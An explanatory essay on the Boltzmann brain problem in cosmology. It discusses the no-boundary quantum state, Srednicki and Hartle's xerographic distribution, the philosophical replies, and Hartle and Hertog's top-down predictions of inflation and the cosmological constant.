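# Hartle and Hertog's Top-Down Cosmology and the Boltzmann Brain Problem

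## Boltzmann brains and the no-boundary state of the universe

A Boltzmann brain is an observer who forms by a random fluctuation and whose memories do not record real events. The name comes from Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who suggested in 1896 that the order around us might be a chance fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. Some current cosmological theories predict far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, who evolved after a Big Bang and have mostly accurate records of the past. If such a theory is true, it seems we are probably Boltzmann brains ourselves. Cosmologists call this the Boltzmann brain problem.

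Stephen Hawking, James Hartle of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Thomas Hertog of KU Leuven developed top-down cosmology, a method for getting predictions from a quantum theory of the whole universe. They start from a description of our situation and calculate from it what we should expect to observe. In *Anthropic Bounds on Λ from the No-Boundary Quantum State* (2013) and *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), Hartle and Hertog use the method mainly to predict the size of the cosmological constant, and they assume in passing that we are not Boltzmann brains. In papers written between 2007 and 2010, Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued that physicists may assume this.

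### Why an empty universe would contain observers

Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, Λ, which is an energy that empty space has everywhere and that does not thin out as space expands. If Λ never changes, matter will thin out until space is almost empty, and the universe will approach de Sitter space, the geometry of an empty universe with a positive Λ.

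Without quantum mechanics, no observer could form in this empty universe, because there would be nothing to build one from. But de Sitter space expands so fast that light from beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, can never reach us. In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Hawking showed that this horizon gives off heat radiation, as the horizon of a black hole does. For the measured value of Λ, the temperature is about 10^-33 electronvolts, or roughly 10^-29 degrees above absolute zero, and it never falls to zero.

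De Sitter space seems to fluctuate like a gas at a fixed temperature. A fluctuation that lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) by an amount ΔS has a probability proportional to exp(−ΔS). Large drops are therefore extremely rare, but in a universe that lasts forever there is time for all of them. Occasionally, two photons would collide with enough energy to make particles. Much more rarely, enough of these collisions would happen close together to make the matter for a brain.

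The same formula implies that most of these observers would be alone. A brain on a planet requires a far larger drop in entropy than a brain alone, and a young universe in which brains could evolve requires an even larger one. The astronomer Arthur Eddington used this point against Boltzmann's suggestion in 1931. He argued that if we owed our existence to a fluctuation, we should expect our surroundings to be as disordered as our existence allows.

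Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, quantifies this by comparing two imaginary universes. Each has the volume of our observable universe, about 10^78 cubic metres. Universe A lasts for one Hubble time, about the present age of our universe. Universe B lasts for a recurrence time, the time a system of finite entropy takes to return close to an earlier state.

Ordinary observers live only in the aftermath of the Big Bang, so both universes have the same number of them. Carroll's lowest figure for this number is 10^11, the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. His highest allows 10^100 observers for each of 10^24 stars, in case advanced civilisations simulate enormous numbers of minds.

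Carroll calculates the number of Boltzmann brains by multiplying the rate at which they form by volume and lifetime. The rate depends on the drop in entropy, which is the brain's mass-energy divided by the temperature. For a brain with only 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, about one gram of matter, the drop is about 10^66, so the rate is about exp(−10^66).

| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
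| Lifetime in seconds | 10^18 | exp(10^122) |
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | practically 0 | exp(10^122) |

The rate hardly matters to the result for universe B, because subtracting 10^66 from 10^122 barely changes it. The definition of a brain and the number of civilisations don't matter much either. The outcome depends on whether brains fluctuate into existence at all and whether the universe lasts long enough. The standard model of cosmology has a constant Λ, which on the face of it gives our own universe a future like B's.

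### The argument

Carroll argues that the problem remains even though we can see that we have bodies, live on a planet and detect radiation left over from the Big Bang, and so are not brains floating in a void. He says these observations only change which fluctuations we should count. Universe B also contains fluctuations that include a body, an office and a telescope with the right radiation entering it, and these vastly outnumber the ordinary observers who see the same things.

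Looking at the sky again a second later would not settle whether we are fluctuations. A sky that came together by chance should fall apart at once, and ours does not, but a memory of having looked twice can also form by chance. Nearly all the observers in universe B who remember making this check are fluctuations.

So the comparison that matters is between observers who have the same evidence. With that in place, the problem takes the form of an argument against any theory T that resembles universe B:

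1. According to T, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, even if we count only observers who have exactly our data (the information that describes us and our records).
2. If T is true, we are equally likely to be any of the observers who have our data.
3. We cannot reasonably accept T while believing that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that if T is true, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. So, given premise 3, we should not accept T.

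Many physicists use a simpler version, in which the last premise is that we are not Boltzmann brains. Then our evidence has a probability of about 1 in universe A and about exp(−10^122) in universe B, so we reject B. Carroll thinks this premise is too strong, since we have no evidence that distinguishes us from a fluctuation with our data. Premise 3 is a weaker claim. A Boltzmann brain's knowledge of physics is as random as its other memories, so anyone who concludes from T that they are a Boltzmann brain no longer has reason to believe T. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable".

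If the argument works, cosmologists could use it to discard models that agree with every observation, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out. There are two main ways to resist it. One is to deny premise 1 by changing the physics, for instance by arguing that brains do not arise in an empty de Sitter vacuum, a possibility that *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* (2026) considers. The other is to accept that the brains exist and deny premise 2, as Srednicki and Hartle do.

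### The no-boundary state

Whether premise 1 holds depends on both the laws of physics and how the universe began. The laws determine only how one moment leads to the next. In 1983 Hartle and Hawking proposed the no-boundary state to describe how the universe began.

A quantum state of the universe assigns a number to every possible arrangement of space and matter, and the squared size of that number gives the arrangement's probability. Hartle and Hawking calculate this number by adding up contributions from all smooth four-dimensional geometries whose only boundary is that arrangement. At the early end of such a geometry, time behaves like a fourth direction of space. The geometry closes off smoothly there, as the Earth's surface does at the South Pole, so it has no edge at which the universe starts.

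This does not pick out a single universe. It gives an ensemble of classical histories, each a possible course for an entire universe under Einstein's equations, and it gives each history a probability. In the simplest models a single field drives inflation, a burst of very fast expansion early on. The histories differ in V, the energy density of that field when inflation starts, and in these models a higher V means more inflation. Hartle and Hertog give the weight of a history as roughly exp(+3π/V). (Other papers have a different constant in place of 3π, and an appendix to the 2015 paper prints a minus sign by mistake.)

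The weight is larger when the energy density V is smaller because it depends on the size of the smooth cap at the beginning. The cap is about half of a four-dimensional sphere, whose radius a grows as V shrinks, with a² proportional to 1/V. It contributes a factor of exp(πa²) to the weight, where a is in Planck lengths, the natural unit of length in quantum gravity, so a large cap has an enormous weight.

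The no-boundary state favours histories that barely inflate. Cosmologists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which stretches lengths by a factor of about 2.7, and our universe needs about 60 to look as flat as it does. Every history in Hartle and Hertog's ensemble has some inflation, but in their model a history's weight falls with its number of e-folds, N, as exp(9π/m²N), where m is the mass of the field that drives inflation. For a realistic mass, Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal* that histories with more than 60 e-folds are less probable than histories with about one by a factor of exp(10^12). Supporters of the proposal do not dispute the tendency. *Stephen William Hawking CH CBE* (Carr, Ellis and colleagues, 2018), a memoir that Hartle and Hertog co-wrote, describes the predictions as "strongly biased towards a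 low level of inflation".

Maldacena (2024), in *Comments on the no boundary wavefunction and slow roll inflation*, identifies a problem separate from Boltzmann brains. The weights favor less inflation, which leaves space more curved, so they predict much more curvature than astronomers' upper limit allows. Our existence does not explain the difference, because we could live about as well in a universe with noticeably more curvature.

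Susskind's objection and Hartle and Hertog's work both use the traditional no-boundary weights, but some recent work questions this starting point. *Inflation and topology from the no-boundary state* (2026) keeps the Hartle-Hawking approach but gives space a different overall shape, and obtains a large universe that agrees with observation. Abdalla and colleagues instead question how the weights become probabilities. Turning a quantum state's number into a probability requires dividing by a quantity called the norm, which Hartle and Hawking took to be the same for every universe. Abdalla and colleagues calculate the norm from the same sum over geometries and find that it varies in a way that cancels the traditional weights, giving every closed universe a probability of almost exactly 1. If they are right, the no-boundary state does not favour universes with little inflation or any others,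 and it makes no useful predictions.

### What occurs and what we observe

The weights give the probability that a history occurs. Hartle and Hertog call this a third-person probability. A first-person probability is the probability that we observe something, given a description of our situation. (Their earlier papers call the two "bottom-up" and "top-down".)

The two probabilities can differ a lot even in ordinary life. Suppose a night bus carries 5 passengers on nine nights out of ten and 55 on the tenth. The third-person probability that tonight's bus is crowded is 10%. But over ten nights the company sells 45 tickets for the quiet buses and 55 for the crowded one, so someone who knows only that they hold one of these tickets should assign a 55% probability to riding the crowded bus. If the bus ran empty on most nights, no passenger would find that out by riding it.

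Hartle, Hawking and Hertog reported in *The No-Boundary Measure of the Universe* (2007) that the no-boundary weights alone favour little inflation, but that conditioning on our data favours more, because a larger universe has more places where we could be. If the universe is large enough to contain copies of us, a first-person probability also requires an assumption about which copy is us. Srednicki and Hartle call this assumption a xerographic distribution.

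### Susskind's objection

Leonard Susskind argued that the no-boundary state gives the wrong probabilities even in the first person. Page (2006) presents an expanded version of the argument in *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions*.

If the accelerating expansion comes from a cosmological constant, the lowest available energy density is that of empty space today, about 10^-123 in Planck units. A history that starts there skips early inflation and is nearly empty de Sitter space from the beginning. Page puts its weight at about exp(10^122.44). A history with enough inflation to match our observations has a weight of at most about exp(10^10.6).

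The empty history's large weight matters because de Sitter space can still produce observers through rare fluctuations. Page multiplies this weight by the probability that a one-kilogram brain fluctuates into existence there, which is exp(−10^69.4) on the most cautious of three estimates. The exponent becomes 10^122.44 − 10^69.4, which is still practically 10^122.44. Almost all observers are then Boltzmann brains, and almost none of them see an orderly world. Page suggests that the share who see even 1,000 bits of order might be about 2^-1000. Counting only observers who see order does not help, because Page finds that they too are much more likely to be fluctuations in an empty history.

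Page's objection to the no-boundary state holds even if the universe is short-lived, although a short lifetime would avoid the problem in Carroll's universe B. Page explicitly supposes that de Sitter space does not last long enough to fill up with brains, or that something else solves that problem. His objection depends on how heavily the no-boundary state weights the empty history, and hardly at all on how long that history lasts.

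Page calls this "a very serious objection" and considers eight possible replies, but finds none completely satisfactory. One is that inflation might make a universe so large that its ordinary observers outnumber the fluctuations despite the weights, provided something stops the empty history from growing in the same way.

Page's conclusion also depends on the kind of reasoning in premise 2, which treats our observations as a random draw from all those that the theory predicts. If we may assume instead that we are not Boltzmann brains, the empty history no longer contributes to the first-person probabilities, because its only observers are Boltzmann brains. The preference for short inflation would remain, and Hartle and Hertog address it separately.

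## Srednicki and Hartle's case for assuming that we are not Boltzmann brains

According to premise 2 of the argument, we are equally likely to be any of the observers who have our data. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle reply that no theory of physics implies this. They regard it as a separate assumption, which physicists may replace if another works better.

### Which copy is us

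Srednicki and Hartle count everything humanity knows as our data. Suppose a theory T predicts N copies of this data, scattered across space and time. What happens next may differ from copy to copy, so to predict what we will see we need a probability ξ_A that we are copy A. These probabilities add up to 1, and together they make up the xerographic distribution, ξ. (Xerography is photocopying.) The probability that we will see some result q is then a sum over all the copies:

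P(we see q) = Σ_A ξ_A × P(copy A sees q)

The theory T gives the third-person probability that copy A sees q. Weighting these probabilities by ξ_A and summing over the copies gives the first-person probability that we see q. Srednicki and Hartle call the pair (T, ξ) a framework and argue that when our data have many copies, observations test T and ξ only together. Premise 2 amounts to choosing the uniform distribution, in which ξ_A is 1/N for every copy.

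T could fix ξ only if it contained some fact about which copy is us. In *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), Srednicki and Hartle show that T contains no such fact, even in a universe without quantum mechanics. In their example, space and time are finite, the laws are deterministic, and T includes the exact initial condition. Anyone who could solve the equations would know where every copy of our data is and what each one will see next, but still not which copy is us. Quantum mechanics does not supply this fact, because its probabilities also concern what occurs in the universe.

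In an earlier paper, *Are We Typical?* (2007), Hartle and Srednicki scored each theory by the probability that our data occur at least once. But in a large enough universe, every theory that allows our data scores close to 1, so we cannot use the data to distinguish between these theories. Frameworks are easier to compare. By Bayes' rule, our belief in a framework after an observation is proportional to our prior belief in it times the probability of the observation under that framework. Srednicki and Hartle take the prior belief in a framework to be the belief in T times the belief in ξ, since T and ξ are independent assumptions.

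### One ordinary observer and a million brains

Srednicki and Hartle consider a theory T that predicts one ordinary observer and a large number of Boltzmann brains, all with our data. Suppose there are a million brains. The ordinary observer's next second will continue the past in the usual way, but the brains' next seconds will all be disordered, because nothing around them matches their records.

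If ξ is uniform, each copy has a weight of 1/1,000,001. Only the ordinary observer sees order, so the probability of seeing an orderly second is about one in a million. If ξ is 0 on every brain and 1 on the ordinary observer, that probability is 1.

A second then passes in an orderly way. Someone who believed equally in the two frameworks should now favour, by a million to one, the one that excludes brains. Even someone who began a thousand to one in favour of uniform ξ should end up a thousand to one against it.

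The result is less impressive once we add a rival theory that has no Boltzmann brains. The rival has only one copy of our data, so it needs no ξ, and it also predicts an orderly second. Suppose we start with equal belief in all three:

| | Probability of an orderly second | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T with uniform ξ | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1/3 | about 1 in 2 million |
| T with ξ = 0 on brains | 1 | 1/3 | about 1/2 |
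| Theory without brains | 1 | 1/3 | about 1/2 |

Observing an orderly second all but eliminates T with uniform ξ. But neither that second nor a billion more like it would favour T with a ξ that excludes brains over the theory without brains.

Whether T survives therefore depends on what we believed about ξ beforehand. Some physicists hold that ξ must always be uniform. They give zero prior probability to T combined with a ξ that excludes brains, so after observing the same orderly second, they shift almost all their belief to the theory without brains. Srednicki and Hartle see "no fundamental justification" for being so certain about ξ, and would let observations count against either part of a framework.

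### Whether waiting proves anything

Carroll's objection to waiting, that a brain can form with a false memory of having waited, applies to this calculation too. Suppose T also predicts a million brains that form one second later, each with our data plus a memory of an orderly second. If we reapply uniform ξ to everyone with the enlarged data, the probability that we are the ordinary observer is again about one in a million. The table assumes that whoever checks the sky is the same observer who made the prediction. Someone who accepts uniform ξ has no reason to grant this, and can reapply ξ every second and never learn anything from the sky.

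So someone who applies uniform ξ consistently cannot refute it by waiting. But at every moment they must expect disorder in the next second, and they must dismiss every memory of having been wrong. The forum post *Forcing Anthropics* imagines someone doing this while a friend beside them keeps correctly predicting that the sky will not explode. The post describes this as a total rejection of science, though not quite a logical contradiction.

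Srednicki and Hartle answer the question of how we know that we are not Boltzmann brains with "we do not know". They do say that a run of successful predictions supports the assumption that we are not Boltzmann brains, but this is true only for people who already trust their records enough to count the successes.

### Two conclusions from the same instability

Srednicki and Hartle have two reasons for setting ξ to zero on brains. The practical reason is that this restores T's ordinary predictions. Under uniform ξ, T makes no firm predictions, because a brain's future is unrelated to its records. The other reason is that the belief that we are Boltzmann brains undermines itself, which is the instability behind premise 3. If we are brains, we have no more reason to believe T than any other theory that allows brains with our data, even one with a completely different external world. Srednicki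 and Hartle therefore make it a "working assumption" that our records are accurate, and they point out that all of science implicitly assumes this.

They credit the self-undermining argument to Carroll's 2004 blog post. In his 2017 paper, Carroll draws a different conclusion from it. He accepts that T with brains excluded would agree with our observations, but says excluding them "seems like cheating". He chooses a ξ that is uniform over everyone who has exactly our data, because observers know what data they have but cannot check whether their records are faithful. A ξ that depends on faithfulness therefore uses information that no observer has.

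Carroll adds that the line between faithful and unfaithful records is hard to draw. A universe like B would contain galaxy-sized fluctuations whose inhabitants could work out the laws of physics correctly. It would also contain observers who believe in a Big Bang until the background radiation vanishes from their telescopes. Carroll asks why we should rule out in advance that we are among them. Srednicki and Hartle agree that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and say they use two categories only for simplicity. In their 2009 paper, they instead give weight only to copies close enough to a Big Bang, but an observer cannot directly check that condition either.

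Carroll's solution is to give T itself a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. He wants cosmologists to modify any model in which Boltzmann brains dominate, or to find a better one. He says explicitly that we should discard such theories before looking at the evidence.

The instability is a reason not to accept T together with uniform ξ, but it is not a reason to give up one rather than the other. Carroll is right that no observation supports setting ξ to zero on brains, but none supports a prior of zero for T either. Carroll's prior has the further drawback that it would settle, without any measurement, the physical facts that determine whether brains form, such as how long the vacuum lasts. Srednicki and Hartle leave those facts open, but they have to treat us as an exception among observers with the same data.

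### Whether our evidence supports being a brain

Several philosophers have since asked whether the instability is real, and whether evidence for T is also evidence that we are brains. Sinan Dogramaci, in *Does My Total Evidence Support That I'm a Boltzmann Brain?* (2020), accepts that most observers with his experiences might be brains, but denies that he should infer he is probably one. He argues that this inference must take all our evidence into account, and that our total evidence blocks it.

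Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, put a related argument in terms of Bayes' rule. If E is our total evidence, then:

odds that I am a brain, given E = odds beforehand × P(E if I am a brain) / P(E if I am ordinary)

An ordinary observer's experiences have to be reasonably coherent, whereas a Boltzmann brain could experience any jumble of sensations. Any particular coherent experience is therefore less probable for a brain, so E lowers the odds that I am one. Dogramaci and Schoenfield say that this holds even if E strongly supports T, and even though T makes it more likely that I am a brain. If A supports B and B supports C, A may still not support C. For example, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 raises the probability that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 would raise the probability that it landed on 3 or 4. But a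 ball that landed on 1 or 2 cannot have landed on 3 or 4.

The weak point in Dogramaci and Schoenfield's argument is the assumption that we were already justified in being confident that we are ordinary. A defender of uniform ξ can answer that if T had a reasonable chance of being true, so did the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. The argument therefore works only if we have another reason to reject uniform ξ.

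Dogramaci and Schoenfield offer an argument against uniform ξ. Suppose I believe equally in T and in a rival theory without Boltzmann brains, and then learn for certain that I am an ordinary observer. Under uniform ξ, I had about a one-in-a-million chance of being ordinary if T is true, and was certain to be ordinary if the rival is true, so my belief in T should fall to about one in a million. More generally, they show that under uniform ξ even an observer who is certain of being ordinary could never have good evidence that most observers with the same evidence are brains. They call this absurd, because an ordinary observer's evidence is trustworthy.

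Defenders of uniform ξ may not find this result absurd, since the reasoning is the same as in the simpler version of the Boltzmann brain argument, where we reject universe B because we are not brains. The result is a bigger problem for Carroll's explanation. If instability were the reason evidence cannot support T, then evidence should be able to support T once we suppose that we are ordinary, but under uniform ξ it still cannot.

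Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines that you swallow a pill you think is aspirin, then read on the bottle that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug labels. Trusting the label gives you a reason to distrust it, but once you distrust it, that reason seems to disappear. Elga shows that Bayes' rule gives a stable answer once we fill in the details. Suppose that only Labelscramble could have made you see those words. Then you should conclude that you took it, because you were much more likely to see them if you had, and this reasoning does not require your eyes to be reliable.

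Elga treats Boltzmann brains in the same way. If we don't assume a uniform ξ, we can be confident that we are ordinary people in a universe full of brains. If we do, we should probably conclude that the universe is small and has no brains, because a brain would be so unlikely to have evidence as coherent as ours. Elga also considers very implausible assumptions under which we should believe that we are brains, and finds that even this belief would be stable.

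If Elga is right, neither Srednicki and Hartle nor Carroll can rely on the instability. Either conclusion could still be correct, since Elga's model gives roughly Carroll's answer if ξ is uniform and Srednicki and Hartle's if it is not. But Elga does not say whether ξ should be uniform.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a reason to think that it should not. It argues that the problem does not come from cosmology, because even in a universe without Boltzmann brains, past order is no evidence about the future unless we start with some bias towards order. A universal inductive prior supplies such a bias by favouring sequences of experience that a short computer program could generate. Observers who use this prior take themselves to be ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of brains is no reason to reject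 a theory. This would answer Carroll's charge of cheating, because excluding brains would follow from a general rule for learning from experience. But we would have to accept that rule in place of uniform ξ.

### Changing the physics instead

Physicists who want to keep uniform ξ can look for a theory in which brains do not dominate. The most direct option is a theory in which the universe is short-lived. Empty space may be unstable, in which case bubbles of a lower-energy vacuum will form in it and expand at nearly the speed of light. Carroll points out that about one bubble would have to form per Hubble time in each Hubble volume (a region about as large as the part of the universe we can observe). At a much lower rate, the space between the bubbles would grow faster than they could fill it, and brains would have unlimited room to form. Carroll calculates that even at the required rate,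 the chance of a bubble reaching Earth in a given century is only about 10^-8.

*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) applies the same idea to a universe that repeats itself. At the rate of brain formation that Carroll uses, ordinary observers outnumber brains if each cycle is shorter than about exp(10^66) years. This limit is far less than the recurrence time of exp(10^122) years.

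Eternal inflation needs a different approach because it can produce infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. The ratio between them then depends on a measure, a rule for counting in an infinite universe. Page (2014), in *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures*, notes that the most popular measures avoid the problem only if new big bangs start more often than brains form, which nobody has proved. Lloyd (2016), in *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem*, estimates that big bangs do start more often, because a fluctuation only has to produce a microscopic seed, which inflation then enlarges. If inflation starts at a high enough energy density, the seed takes less energy than a brain.

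Page prefers measures that do not depend on this. One of his earlier proposals gives a moment at time t a weight of 1/(1 + t²), with t in units of the Planck time, so that the distant future hardly counts. Another counts observations only until their average density peaks, which is long before Boltzmann brains make most of them. Page admits that these rules are ad hoc. Srednicki and Hartle would say that a measure which does not follow from the underlying physics belongs in ξ. On that view, choosing a measure because it suppresses brains is much like setting ξ to zero on them. A measure that did follow from the physics would make uniform ξ well defined, but no one would be obliged to adopt uniform ξ.

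Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argue in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) that brains may not form in empty space. As matter thins out, each region inside a horizon settles into a vacuum state that does not change with time. The region has a temperature, but no moving particles produce it, as they would in a gas. The quantum state still gives a nonzero probability of finding a brain. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015), they interpret this as the probability that someone would find a brain if they made a measurement. An empty universe has nobody to make a measurement, so no brain forms there.

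Their argument assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and requires an infinite number of possible independent quantum states. If the region inside our horizon is all there is, the number is finite, about exp(10^122), and the universe never fully settles. Boltzmann brains would then form after all. Boddy and colleagues think the number could still be infinite if the laws of physics also allow a vacuum with Λ = 0.

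Lloyd objects using decoherent histories, a formalism that Hartle developed with Murray Gell-Mann. It assigns probabilities to sequences of events without needing an observer, as long as the sequences do not interfere with one another. Lloyd applies it to an oscillator in its lowest energy state. The oscillator's energy never changes, but we can also describe the oscillator by its phase, which is how far it is through a swing. The same unchanging state is then a combination of histories in which the phase moves steadily forward, and these histories do not interfere. Lloyd argues that the thermal state of de Sitter space also contains histories in which events occur, which can include the formation of brains.

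Boddy and colleagues accept the mathematics but not the conclusion, because the formalism also allows a description in which nothing happens, so the number of brains would depend on which description we choose. They tentatively propose that an event is real only if it leaves a lasting mark on its surroundings, which cannot happen in a stationary vacuum. Carroll adds that under Lloyd's criterion almost any universe would contain brains, including one with no cosmological constant and a temperature of zero.

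The answer may differ in other interpretations of quantum mechanics. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) argues that in Bohmian mechanics, where particles or fields have definite configurations at all times, each model clearly determines whether brains form. Hartle's formalism does not determine this without a further rule for choosing between descriptions. A physicist who uses it therefore cannot rely on a stationary vacuum alone to rule out the brains, and has more reason to want an assumption like Srednicki and Hartle's.

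## How Hartle and Hertog predict what we observe from the no-boundary state

Hartle and Hertog adopt the assumption that we are not Boltzmann brains and use it in a calculation. Their top-down method goes back to *Populating the Landscape* (2006), where Hawking and Hertog contrasted it with the bottom-up method of starting at the beginning of the universe and calculating how probable each history is.

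### The box model

Hartle and Hertog introduce the method with a toy universe made of boxes. Each box is a Hubble volume, and its colour, red or blue, represents what we see in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Each box has probability p_E of containing an observer, and all the observers are copies of us. The universe has only two possible histories, one with N₁ boxes, all red, and the other with N₂ boxes, all blue. The third-person probabilities of these histories are p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1.

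We can see red only if the red history occurs and contains at least one observer. A single box is empty with probability 1 − p_E, so all N boxes of a history are empty with probability (1 − p_E)^N. The chance of at least one observer is therefore 1 − (1 − p_E)^N. Hartle and Hertog multiply each history's third-person probability by this chance, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

P(we see red) = p₁[1 − (1 − p_E)^N₁] / { p₁[1 − (1 − p_E)^N₁] + p₂[1 − (1 − p_E)^N₂] }

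Hartle and Srednicki used this at-least-one rule in 2007 to score whole theories, and Hartle and Hertog apply it to the histories within one theory. Once a history is certain to contain us, further copies of us don't increase its weight.

Suppose the red history has a million boxes and a probability of 0.01, the blue history has ten boxes and a probability of 0.99, and p_E is 0.00001. The red history contains ten observers on average, so it almost certainly contains at least one. The blue history has only about a 0.0001 probability of containing one. Multiplying each history's probability by its probability of containing at least one observer gives about 0.01 for red and 0.0001 for blue. The probability that we see red is therefore about 99%, even though the red history has only a 1% chance of occurring.

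Keeping the same boxes and changing p_E gives the three limiting cases that Hartle and Hertog discuss:

| p_E | Observers are | Chance of at least one in red | Chance of at least one in blue | P(we see red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | rare in both histories | 0.001 | 10^-8 | 99.9% |
| 10^-5 | common in red, rare in blue | almost 1 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.5 | common in both histories | 1 | 0.999 | 1% |

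When observers are rare everywhere, the chance of finding one is close to N × p_E, so each history counts in proportion to its number of boxes. Cosmologists call this volume weighting. Some add it to a theory as an extra assumption, but here it follows from our being rare. When observers are common everywhere, both chances are close to 1 and the first-person probabilities equal the third-person ones. When observers are common in the large history but rare in the small one, the large history has nearly all the probability if p_E is small enough.

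Nobody can calculate p_E, because it depends on the accidents of several billion years of evolution. But the prediction doesn't depend on p_E if observers are rare in every history or common in every history. If they are rare in the small history and common in the large one, we only need to know that the small history's weight is negligible.

The formula also includes anthropic selection without a separate principle. If observers cannot live in blue boxes, the chance of at least one observer in the blue history is zero, and we are certain to observe red.

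### How the method selects eternal inflation

As the first section explained, the no-boundary state gives each history a weight of about exp(3π/V), which favours histories that barely inflate. Hartle and Hertog first try to correct this with volume weighting. Inflation by N_e e-folds multiplies the volume of space by exp(3N_e), so in their simplest model the first-person probability is:

P(N_e) ∝ exp(3N_e + 9π/m²N_e)

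They conclude that we have a significant probability of finding ourselves in a universe with a lot of inflation, but their formula doesn't support this for a realistic mass of the inflation field. With m = 10^-5, the exponent is about 2.8 × 10^11 for one e-fold and only 4.7 × 10^9 for 60. Longer inflation eventually raises the exponent again, but short inflation remains enormously more probable. By their rough estimates, a history that starts at the Planck density, beyond which the equations are unreliable, has about 1.5 × 10^10 e-folds and an exponent of 4.5 × 10^10.

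Hartle and Hertog get a different outcome when they include quantum fluctuations. If the field starts high enough, its fluctuations are larger than its steady roll downhill, and inflation becomes eternal. In this model the threshold is a field value of about 1/√m, well below the Planck scale at about 1/m. Histories that start above the threshold become so large, perhaps infinite, that they almost certainly contain our data. Histories that start below it stay small and probably do not contain us. This is the mixed case of the box model, so the at-least-one rule selects eternal inflation.

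Hartle and Hertog say only that p_E is very small, but their formulas allow a rough estimate of how small it must be for eternal inflation to dominate. With m = 10^-5, a history at the threshold of eternal inflation has a no-boundary weight of about exp(2 × 10^6), against exp(2.8 × 10^11) for a history with one e-fold. Eternal inflation therefore dominates only if the chance that the short history contains us is below about exp(−2.8 × 10^11). If every bit of information in our data halves p_E, the data must contain about 4 × 10^11 bits, or 50 gigabytes. Everything humanity knows easily exceeds that, but a vague description such as "some intelligent observer" contains far less.

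Every eternally inflating history has a probability of about 1 of containing at least one observer, so the relative probabilities of these histories depend on their no-boundary weights, which favour a low energy density. We are therefore most likely to observe a history that starts at the lowest energy density that allows eternal inflation.

### Predicting the cosmological constant

In 1987 Steven Weinberg used anthropic reasoning to set an upper limit on the cosmological constant, Λ. If Λ were much larger than about 10^-122 in Planck units, space would expand too fast for galaxies to form. If all values below the limit are equally probable, we should expect one not far below it, and the observed value of about 10^-123 fits well.

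The argument gets worse if other quantities vary too, such as Q, the size of the density fluctuations in the early universe, measured at about 10^-5. Larger fluctuations collapse sooner, before Λ can pull the matter apart, so the upper limit on Λ rises as Q³. If Q and Λ both vary and we give every combination in the allowed range the same prior probability, the most probable Λ is several orders of magnitude too large.

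Hartle and Hertog replaced this uniform prior with the no-boundary state in their 2013 paper. They assume a landscape, a theory in which the fields that drive inflation can roll down many valleys. The height of a valley's lowest point is the value of Λ that its inhabitants would measure, and the valley's shape determines Q. The probability that we come from a given valley is the no-boundary weight at its threshold for eternal inflation. This weight is roughly exp(c/Q^α), where c is a positive constant and α is at most 2 and depends on the valley's shape. The weight hardly depends on Λ, because Λ is tiny compared with the energy density during inflation.

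They then multiply this weight by the fraction of protons that are in galaxies 11 billion years after the Big Bang. If Q is above about 10^-3, most of the matter that collapses ends up in massive black holes. If Q is below about 10^-5, galaxies do not form in time. The no-boundary weight rises steeply as Q decreases, so the most probable Q is at the lower edge of this range, about 10^-5. With Q fixed at this value, Weinberg's original argument works again, and the most probable Λ is close to the observed one.

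| Prior | Data about our surroundings | Most probable Q | Most probable Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-boundary | Galaxies with stars by 11 billion years | 10^-5 | 10^-123 |
| Uniform | Galaxies with stars by 11 billion years | well above 10^-5 | 10^-119 |
| No-boundary | Galaxies with stars at any time | 10^-6 | 10^-127 |
| No-boundary | Galaxies at any time, with or without stars | 10^-10 | not given |

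### Which data to include

The last two rows of the table show how much the prediction depends on the data. Life does not require the universe to be its present age, so traditional anthropic arguments give no reason to include its age in the data. But if Hartle and Hertog leave the age out, the no-boundary weight favors values of Q so low that galaxies form much later than ours did, and both predictions are wrong.

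Hartle and Hertog do not think this counts against the theory. They compare leaving out the age of the universe to an experimenter failing to correct for a known effect. We know how old the universe is, and we should leave out known information only if doing so doesn't change the answer.

That is a reasonable rule, but it limits what the success with Q can show. Q comes out at 10^-5 because galaxies had to form by a certain time and the prior falls steeply as Q increases. Any other quantum state that makes small Q much more probable would give the same result, and Hartle and Hertog say they have no evidence that theirs is the only one that works. They also propose to search all our data for correlations that the theory predicts with high probability, without listing in advance any that it must predict. A physicist who searches this way can count the successes and attribute the failures to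 missing data, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be if the physicist had chosen the test beforehand.

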